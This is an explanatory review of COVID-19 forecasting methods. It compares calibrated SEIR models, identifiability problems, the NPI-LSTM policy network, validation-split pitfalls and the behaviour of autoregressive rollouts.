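A modeller can also work out what β must have been instead of choosing a curve for it. The Irish government's advisers did this with a nine-compartment SEIR model, which had separate compartments for people without symptoms, people waiting for a test result and people isolating. *Calibrating COVID-19 SEIR models with time-varying effective contact rates* (Gleeson, Murphy and colleagues, 2021) explains the method, which runs the model's equations backwards to solve for β.

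They first fit a spline, a flexible smooth curve, to the daily number of confirmed cases. If 400 people a day receive a positive result after an average wait of 3.6 days, about 1,440 infected people must be waiting for one. They then use the model's equations to calculate, from changes in that number, how many people were infectious but did not yet have symptoms, and from that how many were exposed. New infections equal the rise in exposed people plus the number who left the exposed compartment. To get β for each day, they divide new infections by the number of infectious people (giving less weight to those who isolate) and by the susceptible share of the population.

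Each step backwards depends on how fast the previous quantity is changing, so small irregularities in the data grow quickly. Gleeson and colleagues smooth the data first because another team, which applied a similar method to raw case counts, sometimes obtained a negative β. In their results for Ireland up to November 2020, the reproduction number crossed 1 near the dates when restrictions changed but not exactly on them, a difference that a model with steps at the official dates would have missed.

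Reiner, Barber and colleagues (2020), of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, did a similar calculation for each US state in *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*. They estimated daily infections from deaths, which they considered more reliable than case counts, and solved an SEIR model for β. They then used regression to relate β to mobility, mask use, tests per person, the usual seasonal pattern of pneumonia deaths and some fixed features of each state, such as population density. To project β, they forecast the inputs that change over time, put them into the regression and corrected the result for its average error over the past two to four weeks.

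This model represents government mandates only through their effect on mobility. A separate regression estimates how much five kinds of mandate, including school closures and stay-at-home orders, reduced movement as recorded by mobile phones and apps. The model therefore reflects what people did, including whether they ignored an order. But if a limit on gatherings moves people from a crowded hall to a park, the model shows a benefit only if they also travel less.

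Reiner and colleagues used the model to compare policies from 22 September 2020 to the end of February 2021. If states kept lifting mandates whatever happened, total US deaths would reach about 1.05 million. If each state reimposed mandates for six weeks whenever daily deaths passed 8 per million people, the total would be about 511,000. If 95 percent of people also wore masks in public, it would be about 382,000. In the second and third scenarios, the timing of mandates depends on the simulated death rate rather than a fixed schedule.

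The season mattered as much as policy in these projections. With mandates reimposed, the model projected about 312,000 further deaths, but when the team removed the seasonal input, it projected only about 102,000 by the end of winter. In tests on held-out data, this input was the most useful predictor in some periods and the least useful in others. The team had to assume that the virus would follow the seasons as pneumonia does, because nobody had yet observed it for a full year.

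### What the equations supply without training

The SEIR equations include some effects that a neural network has to learn or its designers have to add, such as the way immunity slows transmission. With an R_0 of 2.5 and no change in behaviour, infections start to decline once 60 percent of people are immune, and about 89 percent eventually catch the virus. The model can predict this even if no country has gone through such an epidemic.

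The equations also include the delay between infection and confirmation. In the Irish model, with typical parameter values, people who later test positive spend 4.9 days exposed, about one day infectious without symptoms and 3.6 days waiting for a result, so confirmed cases trail infections by an average of nine or ten days. Finally, everyone who leaves one compartment enters another, so the number of people infected in the model can never exceed the population.

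These advantages depend on assumptions that can be wrong. The basic equations assume the population is fully mixed, so anyone is equally likely to infect anyone else. The IHME model relaxes this slightly with an extra parameter for imperfect mixing, but it still has no age groups and no travel between states. The basic equations also assume that immunity is permanent, which became a serious error when later variants reinfected many people.

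Compartmental models do not supply the future value of the transmission rate β. Gleeson and colleagues illustrated this with two scenarios starting on 11 November 2020. In one, the reproduction number stayed at 0.9. In the other, it was 0.5 for three weeks and 1.4 after that. They ran each scenario 1,000 times with different plausible values for the other parameters, such as the length of the infectious period and the share of infections without symptoms. The choice of future reproduction number affected the results more than all of these uncertainties. Linka and colleagues considered letting the reproduction number change randomly from day to day. This approach can fit almost any past epidemic, but they rejected it because it gives little basis for predicting the next one.

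### Why early data can fit opposite futures

Even the past value of β can be hard to determine. A model's parameters are identifiable if only one set of values, or a narrow range, fits the data. Early in an epidemic, they often aren't identifiable, because case counts mainly show how fast infections are growing, and many combinations of parameters produce the same growth rate.

Two versions of a model can produce the same early case counts but predict opposite outcomes from a lockdown. In a simplified model without the exposed compartment, infections initially grow at a rate of β − γ a day. This rate is 0.2 if β is 0.5 and γ is 0.3, and also if β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1. If a lockdown then halves β, the growth rate in the first version becomes 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, and infections halve every two weeks. In the second it becomes 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, and infections double every two weeks. The infectious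 period, 1/γ, is 3.3 days in the first version and 10 days in the second. Linka and colleagues cite published values for COVID-19 that ranged from 3 to 18 days.

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, found the same problem in real data. In their model, susceptible people enter confinement at one rate, q, and leave it at another, p, because their work requires it or they break the rules. The reproduction number eventually settles at R_0 × p/(p + q). If this is below 1, confinement ends the epidemic; otherwise, confinement only slows it. Case growth slows at first either way, so an early slowdown doesn't show whether confinement will end a country's epidemic.

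The team fitted the model to Spanish data from 1 to 29 March 2020, which included the first two weeks of lockdown. The fit was good, but the range of plausible forecasts included both a flattening epidemic and continued exponential growth. The model gave only a 26 percent chance that the measures in force would produce a peak. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The forecast assumed the earlier measures, so the April peak doesn't show that it was wrong.

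Even with complete, noise-free data, the model's forecasts varied widely. Castro and colleagues showed this by simulating an epidemic with the model and then fitting the model to the simulated growth phase. The simulation used typical parameter values from the fit to Spanish data, which imply an R_0 of about 20, far above the usual estimates near 3. The team warns that parameters fitted to such a simple model also reflect the effects of whatever it leaves out, so they need not match the quantities they are named after.

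The choice of compartments can also change the estimated R_0. *Compartmental Models for COVID-19 and Control via Policy Interventions* (Mehta and Kasmanoff, 2022) fitted several models to the same Italian data from January to April 2020. The estimate was 1.48 without an exposed compartment, 2.27 with one, and 3.03 with several levels of severity added. When the model with only the exposed compartment added started with 0.01 percent of the population infected instead of a single person, its estimate dropped to 0.40, which is impossible for a growing epidemic. Some of the variation in the estimates must therefore come from failed fits, not just from a lack of information in the data.

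Modellers usually fix some parameters using other evidence, such as clinical studies. The DELPHI team set the share of infections detected at 20 percent because a wide range of values fit the case counts but led to very different predictions. Fixing a parameter makes the others easier to estimate, but any error in the fixed value carries over into those estimates.

### Complaints and replies

According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, IHME objected in March 2020 that most SEIR models projected millions of deaths, could not predict when deaths would peak, and did not account for the effects of government measures or people's own behaviour. It instead released a statistical model that fitted a curve to deaths, and used it for public forecasts for less than six weeks. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* dates the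 switch to a combination of curve fitting and SEIR equations to 4 May. Reiner and colleagues explain that simple statistical models had been enough for the first months, but once states began to lift restrictions at different times, the institute needed a model that represented transmission directly.

Castro and colleagues make a related argument against fitted growth curves, which always level off and so can't represent an epidemic that a lockdown slows but does not stop, or the plateaus that lasted for months in Spain and Italy. An SEIR model can have the same fault if its modeller chooses a β that always falls, as with the exponential and arctan curves.

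Machine-learning researchers more often complained that the standard equations keep β constant. Janko and colleagues gave this as a reason to predict β from NPIs with machine learning. The objection applies to the textbook model, but hardly to the models that governments and major institutes used, nearly all of which let β vary. A more lasting difficulty is that many of the factors that affect β are not measured. In 2024, Liu and DeVries, in *Prediction of daily new COVID-19 cases*, still named unquantified factors as the reason accurate forecasts were so hard. Reiner and colleagues responded by describing their results as "helpful guides, rather than definitive maps" and presenting them as a range of outcomes under stated conditions.

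Miikkulainen's team objected that the effect of an NPI depends on the country and on which other NPIs are in force. Modellers had a weaker reply to this objection. Wilk and colleagues use a separate b for each country, which allows for differences in overall transmission, but in their model closing schools still cuts transmission by the same share in all 42 countries, whether workplaces are open or shut. A modeller could add a term for every pair of measures, but 13 measures would require 78 more parameters, and most of these would be hard to estimate because governments imposed so many of the measures together.

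## How does a neural network learn transmission from a policy history?

A modeller has to write a term for every interaction between NPIs in a compartmental model. Miikkulainen's team instead trained a neural network, the NPI-LSTM, to learn the combined effect of a set of NPIs from the records of 20 countries. The team also built some assumptions about policy into the network before training.

### Two branches

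To predict the daily case ratio for one day, the NPI-LSTM takes the ratios of the previous 21 days (r) and the levels of eight NPIs over 21 days (A, a grid of 168 numbers). It combines them as

predicted ratio = (1 − g(A)) × h(r)

The function h turns the recent ratios into a growth ratio, which the team describes as the epidemic's own rate of growth. The function g turns the policy record into a number between 0 and 1, and the model reduces the growth ratio by that fraction. If h is 1.20 and g is 0.15, the prediction is 1.20 × (1 − 0.15) = 1.02.

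Each function is a separate LSTM with 32 units. An LSTM works through its input one day at a time, and every unit carries a number, its memory, from each day to the next. On day t the memory becomes

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × u_t

Here u_t is a new value the unit calculates from the day's input, i_t sets how much of u_t to add to the memory, and f_t sets how much of the old memory to keep. Both i_t and f_t lie between 0 and 1, and the unit recalculates them daily from the new input and the previous day's outputs of all 32 units. To produce its output, the unit squeezes its memory into the range from −1 to 1 and multiplies the result by a third factor, calculated in the same way as i_t and f_t.

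This memory lets the network represent delays. Suppose a unit keeps 90 percent of its memory each day and adds 0.05 on every day schools are closed. Its memory reaches 0.26 after a week of closure and 0.45 after three weeks, so the predicted effect of the closure can build gradually, as it does in case counts.

After the last day, each branch multiplies each of its 32 outputs by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. A final function keeps the result in a sensible range. For g this is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which lies between 0 and 1. For h it is the softplus, ln(1 + e^x), which is positive and has no upper limit.

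With the standard LSTM equations, the two branches together have 9,666 adjustable parameters. The Oxford record for 20 countries up to 6 May 2020 provides at most about 2,100 examples with a full 21 days of history. A network with this many parameters can memorise so few examples, and the team split the network into g and h partly to make learning from little data easier.

### Why stricter policy can't raise the prediction

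The team also required g never to fall when any NPI becomes stricter. To ensure this, the program prevents negative parameters in the policy branch by replacing each parameter with its absolute value after every training step, so −0.3 becomes 0.3.

If a government had closed schools a week earlier, the input for those seven days would be higher. Every weight is positive or zero, so u_t, i_t and f_t can only rise or stay the same. The memory starts at zero and receives only positive additions, so it can also only rise, and the increase carries forward to the last day. The weighted sum of the outputs then rises, which raises the sigmoid and lowers 1 − g. The other branch doesn't receive the policy record, so it can't offset the fall.

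Only the bias in the final layer of g may be negative. Without this exception, the sum would never be below zero and the sigmoid would never be below 0.5, so the network would predict that policy halves growth even in a country with no restrictions.

The guarantee covers a single day's prediction from a given set of past ratios. In a longer forecast, the network takes its own predictions as inputs, so stricter policy also changes what goes into h, and the team placed no such constraint on h.

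### From the ratio to a case count

The predicted ratio describes growth in a seven-day average, so the team has to work backwards to get the number of new cases for a single day. For example, a country of 10 million people might have 100,000 recorded cases and an average of 1,000 new cases a day over the past week, with 900 on the oldest day. If the predicted ratio is 1.02, the correction for immunity multiplies it by 0.99, the share of the population without a recorded case, and the average should rise to 1,009.8. The seven-day total must therefore rise by about 69. Since the oldest day's 900 cases drop out of the total, the new day's count must be about 969.

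If a tighter policy raises g from 0.15 to 0.20, the ratio is 0.96, the average falls to about 950, and the new day's count is 553. This small increase in g cuts that day's cases by 43 percent because the entire change in the average has to come from one day. At a g of 0.30, the formula gives −279 cases, so a program using it needs to set negative results to zero.

### Training

During training, the program predicts the ratios for 32 past examples at a time, measures the average absolute difference between its predictions and the actual ratios, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces this error. Miikkulainen and colleagues chose absolute error over the more common squared error because their data were noisy. A backlog that throws one prediction off by 0.5 counts as much as 2,500 ordinary errors of 0.01 under squared error, but only as much as 50 under absolute error.

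The team set aside the last 14 days of data, 7 to 20 May 2020, for testing. It limited the remaining ratios to between 0 and 2 and split the examples at random, using 90 percent to adjust the parameters and 10 percent for validation. Training stopped once the error on the validation examples had not improved for 20 passes through the data, and the program restored the parameters that had given the lowest validation error. Training took less than five minutes on a 2018 laptop.

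The random validation split is a weak safeguard against overfitting. Examples from consecutive days in one country share 20 of their 21 days of history, so nearly every validation example has almost the same history as a training example. Validation can show whether the network has begun to fit the noise in single examples, but not whether it has learned patterns specific to March and April. The test in May could show that, because all of its days came after the training period.

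### What the design assumes

The network computes the same g for any two countries with the same policy record. If Brazil and Belgium have had identical NPI levels for three weeks, it predicts the same proportional reduction in growth for both, whatever their housing, incomes or trust in government. Miikkulainen's team objected to fixed NPI effects in epidemiological models, but that objection partly applies to its own network. The network can learn how NPIs interact, but not that closing schools works better in one country than in another.

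One practical reason to share a single function across countries is that no country had tried enough policies to teach a network much. Chronopoulos, Chrysikou and colleagues (2023) give some support for this approach in *Deep Neural Network Estimation in Panel Data Models*. They forecast new cases in the G7 countries with neural networks for panel data (records of several countries over time) and found significant gains over linear panel models and nonlinear time-series models. Yurk and Abu-Mostafa (2021) instead built a network for business closures and reopenings at the county level, because policymakers wanted to know where closures would do the most good.

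The NPI-LSTM also receives no country name, population density or age structure, so local differences can affect its forecasts only through the past 21 ratios. This makes it possible to apply the network to a country outside its training data. When the team applied it to Italy from 16 March 2020, with a full lockdown as input, it predicted far fewer cases than Italy went on to have. The team suggested that Italians may not yet have been following the rules closely and that the population may have been older and more susceptible than elsewhere.

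Another possible explanation is how the policy record treats regional rules. The team dated Italy's lockdown from 23 February. But Riccardi, Gemignani and colleagues (2020) coded Italy's measures themselves in *Optimisation of non-pharmaceutical measures in COVID-19 growth via neural networks*. They describe the earliest step as "red zones" in the north and date the national lockdown to 8 March. The Oxford tracker records a regional rule at its full level, and the NPI-LSTM ignores the flag that marks it as regional, so the network probably received three weeks of national lockdown when most Italians had lived through about one.

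Zehtabian and colleagues tried to supply some of the missing local information by adding the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture, which score each country on traits such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. One difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that culturally similar countries such as Sweden and Norway chose very different policies.

The rule that stricter policy never raises transmission keeps the network from learning that restrictions cause the surges that prompted them. Zehtabian and colleagues' simplest model does not have this rule. It is a single LSTM with 64 units that takes the case ratio and twelve NPI levels together. They built it to test whether a network could select what mattered without a modeller's help. In such a network, the effect of a policy can also depend on the state of the epidemic, which the NPI-LSTM's multiplication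 does not allow.

The constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. If strict rules coincide with rapid growth in the training data, the network may minimize its error by setting the effect near zero, which underestimates the policy. The network also can't represent a measure that increases transmission, such as a university closure that sends infected students home to their families.

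The function g also cannot represent people growing tired of a lockdown. It covers only 21 days of policy history, so it has the same value on day 22 of an unchanged lockdown as on day 100.

The data don't determine the value of g, so it can't be interpreted as the share of transmission that a policy prevents. Suppose h is 1.9 and g is 0.5 under lockdown and 0.2 under light restrictions. The predicted ratios are then 0.95 and 1.52. The network would predict the same ratios if h were about 1.58 and g were 0.4 under lockdown and 0.04 under light restrictions. Only the comparison between the two policies has a fixed meaning, because the predicted ratio under lockdown is 62.5 percent of the ratio under light restrictions in both cases.

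h also does not measure growth without policy, because the ratios it receives already reflect earlier policy. After three weeks of lockdown, for example, they will already be lower. Each ratio also closely resembles the previous day's, since both come from overlapping averages, so h can predict the next day's ratio fairly well with very little contribution from g. A small one-day error is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned the effect of policy.

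### Later versions and the Valencia network

*IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* published the work in 2021. The project's page, evolution.ml's *Augmenting Human Decision Making*, lists one additional author, Darren Sargent. The core design stayed the same. Zehtabian and colleagues and Lozano and colleagues both cite the journal version and describe the same two LSTMs, combined in the same way. XPRIZE gave entrants in its competition code for an LSTM of this kind and for a simple linear model, along with a trained standard predictor.

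The team made a larger change on 10 October 2021, when it began training the predictor on cases per 100,000 people instead of ratios. It had far more data by then, according to evolution.ml's *AI-based Intervention Recommendations for COVID-19*, which accompanied the project's online demonstration. The team still didn't supply vaccination rates or variants as inputs, reasoning that case histories reflect them implicitly. But case histories can reflect them only after they have affected case numbers. Two countries with the same three weeks of cases and policies get the same forecast, even if one has just vaccinated most of its population and the other hasn't started.

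The Valencia team, whose network Lozano and colleagues describe, kept the formula (1 − g) × h and the 21-day window but used a different version of h for each group of places. The team sorted 236 countries and regions into 15 groups by how their reported cases per 100,000 people changed over time. It used k-means clustering, which puts each place in the group whose average curve is closest to its own, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups stop changing. The team chose 15 groups because adding more than that made little difference.

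One reference version of h worked well for 135 of the places. It begins with a convolutional layer of 64 filters. Each filter slides along the 21 ratios and calculates a weighted sum of eight consecutive days, so it can respond to a short pattern, such as a week of steady acceleration, wherever it occurs. The results go to a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the window once from the oldest day to the newest and once in reverse. Both directions cover only past days, so the network uses no future data. For the remaining places, the team trained eight cluster models, each with two convolutional layers and two bidirectional LSTMs. Adding these models lowered the average error of three-week forecasts by about 9 percent.

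The policy branch is an LSTM followed by two further layers. Of the competition's twelve indicators, the team used only the eight for closures. The clusters give the network rough information about the kind of epidemic a place has had, but policy still has the same effect everywhere in the model. Because the clusters come from past case curves, a place whose epidemic changes can be left with a model that suits its earlier history.

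### Predicting from policy codes alone

A model can also predict transmission without memory or data on past infections. Sruthi, Biswal and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting and interpreting COVID-19 transmission rates from the ensemble of government policies*, predicted transmission in American states from 14 policies and one Google mobility measure. They coded the policies by hand from governors' press releases, in finer detail than the Oxford tracker. For example, they coded restaurant restrictions on six levels, from completely closed, through takeaway only and several seating limits, to normal occupancy. They left out schools, which were closed throughout the period, because the data held no information about the effect of opening them.

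Sruthi and colleagues predicted the number of new cases a day divided by the number of active cases, averaged over a week. This ratio is close to the transmission rate of a compartmental model while few people are immune. They matched each week's policies with the following week's transmission, citing an incubation period of five to six days. But incubation ends when symptoms begin, and a case is counted only after a test and a report. If the delay from infection to report is nearer the two weeks that Miikkulainen's team assumed, many of the new cases that Sruthi and colleagues matched with a policy came from infections that preceded it.

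XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts the data by a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether bars are closed, and adds a small correction to reduce the error that the earlier trees left. The final model had 1,300 trees, each with at most three conditions in a row. It contains no assumption that stricter policy reduces transmission.

The data covered 51 jurisdictions over 21 weeks from March to August 2020, or 1,071 state-weeks. Sruthi and colleagues trained the model on a random 80 percent and tested it on the other 20 percent. Its predictions accounted for 79 percent of the variation in transmission in the training data and 76 percent in the test data (R-squared of 0.79 and 0.76).

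Riccardi and colleagues also left past infections out of their networks for Italy and Taiwan, because they wanted to search for better combinations of measures, which is awkward with a model that relies on past infections. But a model without past infections has to attribute every change in transmission to its remaining inputs. If people in a state voluntarily became more careful in April, the model can only attribute the resulting drop in transmission to the rules in force that month.

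### Random and time-ordered tests

The model of Sruthi and colleagues achieved an R-squared of 0.76 on unseen data, but this test was easier than forecasting because a random 80 percent of state-weeks were used for training. If a test example is Ohio in the second week of June, there is a 96 percent chance that the training data include Ohio in at least one of the adjacent weeks, and a 64 percent chance that they include both. Ohio's rules and transmission rate will usually have changed little between those weeks. The combination of 14 policy codes and a mobility figure is also distinctive enough to identify the state and time of year, even though the model receives neither as an input. The model can therefore do well by interpolating between neighbouring weeks.

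This is interpolation, filling a gap in a record when both sides of the gap are known. It is useful for reconstructing missing data, but a forecaster in June has no data from July. In a fair test of forecasting, the model is trained on all the data up to a certain date and tested on later data. The small difference between 0.79 and 0.76 shows only that the model did almost as well on the gaps as on the weeks around them. Sruthi and colleagues got similar results with five different random divisions of the data, but this isn't evidence of how well the model predicts later weeks.

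Yeung, Roewer-Despres and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Growth in Confirmed COVID-19 Infection Cases*, measured how much the choice of test matters. They used data from 114 countries between April and September 2020 to predict how much each country's cumulative cases would grow over the next 14 days. The inputs included Oxford policy indicators, current case figures and Hofstede's six cultural scores. They trained five kinds of model, none of which had any memory of earlier days, and tested them in three ways. The best models were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and AdaBoost, which combines small trees and gives more weight to the examples that earlier trees predicted badly.

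| Test data | Best model | R-squared | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random country-days | Random forest | 0.959 | 0.031 |
| Later country-days | AdaBoost | 0.513 | 0.089 |
| Countries absent from training | AdaBoost | 0.574 | 0.167 |

An error of 0.031 means that predicted growth was off by about 3 percentage points. The error nearly tripled when the models predicted a later period, and R-squared fell by almost half. Yeung and colleagues explain that in the random test the models could interpolate between training days from the whole six months. Interpolating is especially easy because the examples overlap. The 14-day growth figures for a Monday and the next day share 13 days of new cases, so a training set that contains one almost contains the answer to the other.

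The test on new countries has a higher R-squared than the test on later days, but also a larger error. This is possible because R-squared measures error relative to how much the outcome varies. In the later period, 93 percent of the test examples had growth between 0 and 50 percent, so even a model that always predicted the average would have made fairly small errors.

A random test can make inputs such as the cultural scores look more useful than they are. By a standard measure of statistical dependence, each of the six scores was more informative about future growth than any single NPI. But a country's scores never change, so together they identify the country much as its name would. A model can use them to find other days from the same country, which helps in a random test but not in a country absent from its training data. Yeung and colleagues suspect that this happened. This calls for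 caution about adding cultural scores to any model of this kind, including the one that Zehtabian and colleagues built.

Even the time-ordered result may be slightly too favourable. Yeung and colleagues trained their models on the earliest 70 percent of the data, then split the remaining 30 percent at random into a validation set and a test set. They used the validation set to choose the best settings for each model, and so relied on data from days right beside the test days, which no forecaster would have had.

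Miikkulainen and colleagues tested the NPI-LSTM's predictions on the final two weeks of data but tested its uncertainty estimates on random days. They trained another model, RIO, to predict the network's errors and put a range around each predicted ratio. To test these ranges, they kept only the 17 of the 30 most affected countries where the network was already most accurate, removed days with a ratio above 2, and held out 14 random days per country. The 95 percent ranges contained the actual ratio 93 percent of the time, and the average one-day error was 0.034, compared with 0.51 in the two weeks of May after the training period. The May test didn't exclude badly predicted countries or extreme days, so the type of split can't account for the whole difference. Even so, ranges that fit errors of 0.034 would have been far too narrow for those two weeks.

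## How does a one-day prediction become a forecast of months?

Miikkulainen's team trained the NPI-LSTM to predict only the next day's ratio. For a longer forecast, the program adds each prediction to the recent ratios as if it were data and runs the network again, a method called autoregressive rollout. The team ran it for 180 days, so the last ratio depends on 179 earlier predictions.

### The rollout step by step

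A rollout starts from a region's population P, its total of recorded cases y, its daily new cases x, its last 21 ratios and its recent NPI levels. It also needs a policy schedule for the days ahead. For each future day n, the program does the following:

1. Take the 21 latest ratios (r) and the matching 21 days of NPI levels (A), using the schedule for days that haven't happened yet.
2. Calculate the predicted ratio, R_n = (1 − g(A)) × h(r).
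3. Recover the day's new cases: x_n = (R_n × (P − y_(n−1)) / P − 1) × 7 × z_(n−1) + x_(n−7), where z is the seven-day average. Replace a negative result with zero.
4. Add x_n to the total of recorded cases and recalculate the seven-day average.
5. Add R_n to the list of ratios, drop the oldest one, and go on to the next day.

Suppose a country of 10 million people has 200,000 recorded cases and a weekly average of 1,000 new cases a day, and the network predicts a ratio of 1.03. The share of people without a recorded case is 0.98, so the new average is 1.03 × 0.98 × 1,000, or 1,009.4. The seven-day total therefore rises by about 66. If the country reported 950 cases on the same day a week earlier, which now drops out of the total, the forecast for the new day is 950 + 66, or 1,016. The next step starts from 201,016 recorded cases and an average of 1,009.4, with the predicted 1.03 as the latest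 of its 21 ratios.

By the 22nd day, the network's input contains no observed ratio at all.

### How a small error grows

The forecast multiplies the case average by a predicted ratio for each day, so errors in the ratios compound. If every predicted ratio is 2 percent too high, the forecast is 1.02^14 ≈ 1.32 times the true value after two weeks. The table shows the resulting error in the forecast average, ignoring immunity.

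| Error in the daily ratio | After 14 days | After 30 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% too high every day | 1.4% | 3% | 20% |
| 2% too high every day | 32% | 81% | 35 times the true value |
| 2% in a random direction each day (typical result) | 8% | 12% | about 30% |

Random errors mostly cancel out, but errors in the same direction don't, and there is good reason to expect a network to make them. If it underestimates the effect of a lockdown, for example, it does so on every day of the lockdown. The feedback also prolongs errors, because a ratio that is too high becomes an input to the next 21 predictions.

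One-day tests are bad at detecting a small constant bias. Even in the 17 countries the team selected for accuracy, the average one-day error was 0.034, and a constant bias of 0.02 can easily go unnoticed within an error of that size. In the team's comparison of five methods, linear regression had the largest one-day errors but came second in forecasting 14-day case totals.

### Recursive and direct forecasts

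Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, compare two ways of forecasting several steps ahead. A recursive forecast applies a one-step model repeatedly, as the NPI-LSTM does. A direct forecast uses a separate model for each horizon, so the model for day 30 predicts that day from today's data, without intermediate predictions that could be wrong. Yeung and colleagues used direct models to predict 14-day growth.

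Green and colleagues show that recursive forecasts don't always have more bias (error that would remain even with unlimited data) and less variance (error from fitting a model to limited data) than direct forecasts, although forecasters commonly assume they do. If a linear model predicts tomorrow from today and yesterday, applying it twice gives another linear model of the same two values. Every direct two-step model of this kind can be produced this way, so neither method has an advantage in bias. With nonlinear models, applying a function to its own output can produce more complicated functions than a direct model of the same size can represent, so the recursive forecast may have more bias or less, depending on the data.

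The variance of a forecast months ahead is the variance of the one-step model multiplied by an amplification factor. For example, if a model's only parameter is b and it predicts each day's cases as b times the previous day's, its forecast for day 180 is today's cases times b^180. When b is near 1, a very small error in b produces an error about 180 times as large in b^180.

Green and colleagues found that recursive forecasts had lower average error and higher variance than direct ones in an experiment with small neural networks on a standard dataset. Those forecasts reached only two steps ahead, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts 180 steps ahead. In their simulations, which are more relevant to epidemics, direct forecasts tended to do better when most of the noise came from measurement, and recursive ones when it came from the process itself. Weekend gaps and backlogs in case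 counts are measurement noise, which is an argument for direct forecasting.

In May 2020, however, there was too little data to train a direct model for long horizons. The team had about 2,100 training examples for predicting one day ahead, but would have had only about 340 for 90 days ahead and none for 180. A direct model would also need the planned policy for every day in between as input, which adds 240 NPI levels for a 30-day forecast, whereas a recursive model can take a schedule of any length.

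A test on data from Lombardy suggests that how well recursion works depends on how far ahead the forecast runs. Dimarco, Ferrarese and Pareschi (2025), in *Augmented data and neural networks for robust epidemic forecasting*, trained a small recursive network on simulated epidemics calibrated to the region. It predicts infections from the previous five days of data and has no policy input. Over ten days in January 2021, it was more accurate than a network trained to obey the equations of a compartmental model. Over about six weeks from 20 November 2020, the equation-based network was more accurate and reproduced the epidemic's peak. The two tests also differed in training data, with 80 days for the short forecast and 30 for the long one.

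### Real inputs in training, predicted inputs in forecasting

During training, the NPI-LSTM always receives true past ratios, a practice called teacher forcing. In a rollout, it increasingly receives its own predictions, which differ from the true ratios.

Some irregularities in real ratios are predictable. For example, a backlog causes a jump that is always followed by a drop seven days later. A network can lower its one-day error by learning this pattern, but the pattern doesn't help in a rollout, where no backlogs occur. Predicted ratios are also smoother than real ones because the network can't predict random noise. After some weeks of unchanged policy, its input may be 21 nearly identical ratios, which real data almost never contain. Training therefore gives little information about how the network behaves on the inputs it receives in a long forecast.

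The loop can also drive predictions to extreme values. Zehtabian and colleagues limited their networks' output to between 0 and 2 during forecasting to keep it from diverging, and considered this especially important for long forecasts. This limit is loose, because a ratio of 2 means cases double every day and grow about 16,000-fold in two weeks. The NPI-LSTM has a built-in upper limit because each LSTM unit's output lies between −1 and 1, but that limit depends on the trained weights and can be far above any realistic ratio.

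One remedy is to replace some of the true inputs with the network's own predictions during training. Another is to measure the training error over a rollout of several days, which penalises errors that build up. Miikkulainen's team trained on single days and used neither remedy.

### Where a long rollout settles

Suppose a government keeps its NPIs at the same levels, A, for months. After 21 days, the policy branch receives the same input every day, so g has a fixed value, g(A). If the predicted ratios settle at some value R*, the other branch eventually receives 21 copies of R*, and the network has to predict R* again:

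R* = (1 − g(A)) × h(R*, R*, …, R*)

This equation depends on the policy but not on the country. The program uses a country's population and recorded cases only to convert ratios to case counts, which it never feeds back into the network. If the equation has only one solution, every country whose rollout settles under this policy ends up with the same ratio.

The Valencia team discovered this by experiment, using the standard predictor that XPRIZE gave all finalists. Valencia IA4COVID's *Qualitative Phase 2 Document* describes runs of 30 to 90 days for 21 countries and regions, including Brazil, Iran and Texas. Under the same NPI levels, the ratio approached the same value in all of them after a transition of about 21 days, whatever the starting date. The team called this the R_n synchronization principle. Lozano and colleagues left a theoretical proof to future work, but the equation above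 provides part of one. It also suggests that the transition takes about 21 days because the old policy and the observed ratios take that long to leave the network's input.

Synchronization is a property of the predictor, not the virus. It was useful to the Valencia team because it let them characterise each combination of NPIs by a single number, the limit. The team calculated this limit for 54,652 of the 7,776,000 combinations and trained another model to estimate the rest. That model's average error of 0.0003 would change a 180-day forecast by only about 6 percent, but the team wanted a precision of about one ten-millionth and didn't use the estimates.

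In a 180-day forecast under constant policy, a country's own recent ratios matter mainly in the first weeks. After that, the ratio settles at its limit. If the limit is below 1, cases decline towards zero. If it is above 1, cases grow until the correction for immunity stops the growth, and then they decline. A second wave is impossible once the ratio has settled, because total recorded cases can only increase, which makes the correction stronger every day. Miikkulainen's team saw both shapes, the steady decline and the single wave, in its 180-day projections and described them as meaningful. But the model's design produces them for almost any settled ratio, so they are not evidence that the network has learned the right ratio for a country.

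Feedback also magnifies the effect of policy. Suppose that h equals 0.23 + 0.8 × R when all 21 of its inputs are R. With no policy effect (g = 0), the ratio settles at 1.15. A policy with g = 0.05 lowers the next day's prediction by 5 percent, but it lowers the limit by 21 percent, to 0.91, because each reduced ratio reduces the ones after it. If g were 0.04, the limit would be 0.95. The difference between these two values of g would be hard to detect in a one-day test, but after a month at these limits, the forecast with g = 0.04 would have nearly four times as many daily cases as the other, starting from the same number.

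### When the limit might not be unique

The equation always has at least one solution for the NPI-LSTM. Its right-hand side is above zero when R* is zero, changes smoothly as R* increases, and can't exceed the network's ceiling, so the two sides must be equal at some point. But it can have several solutions. If they were 0.90, 1.00 and 1.15, for example, rollouts starting below 1.00 might settle at 0.90 and those starting above it at 1.15. Two countries with identical policies would then get opposite forecasts because of a small difference in their recent ratios. A rollout might also oscillate indefinitely.

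Neither can happen if the network responds weakly enough to its inputs. Suppose that changing each of the 21 ratios by at most some amount always changes the prediction by at most 80 percent of that amount. If two countries permanently adopt the same policy, then once their old policies have left the input, the largest difference between their ratios shrinks by at least a fifth every 21 days. Both countries' ratios therefore approach the same limit.

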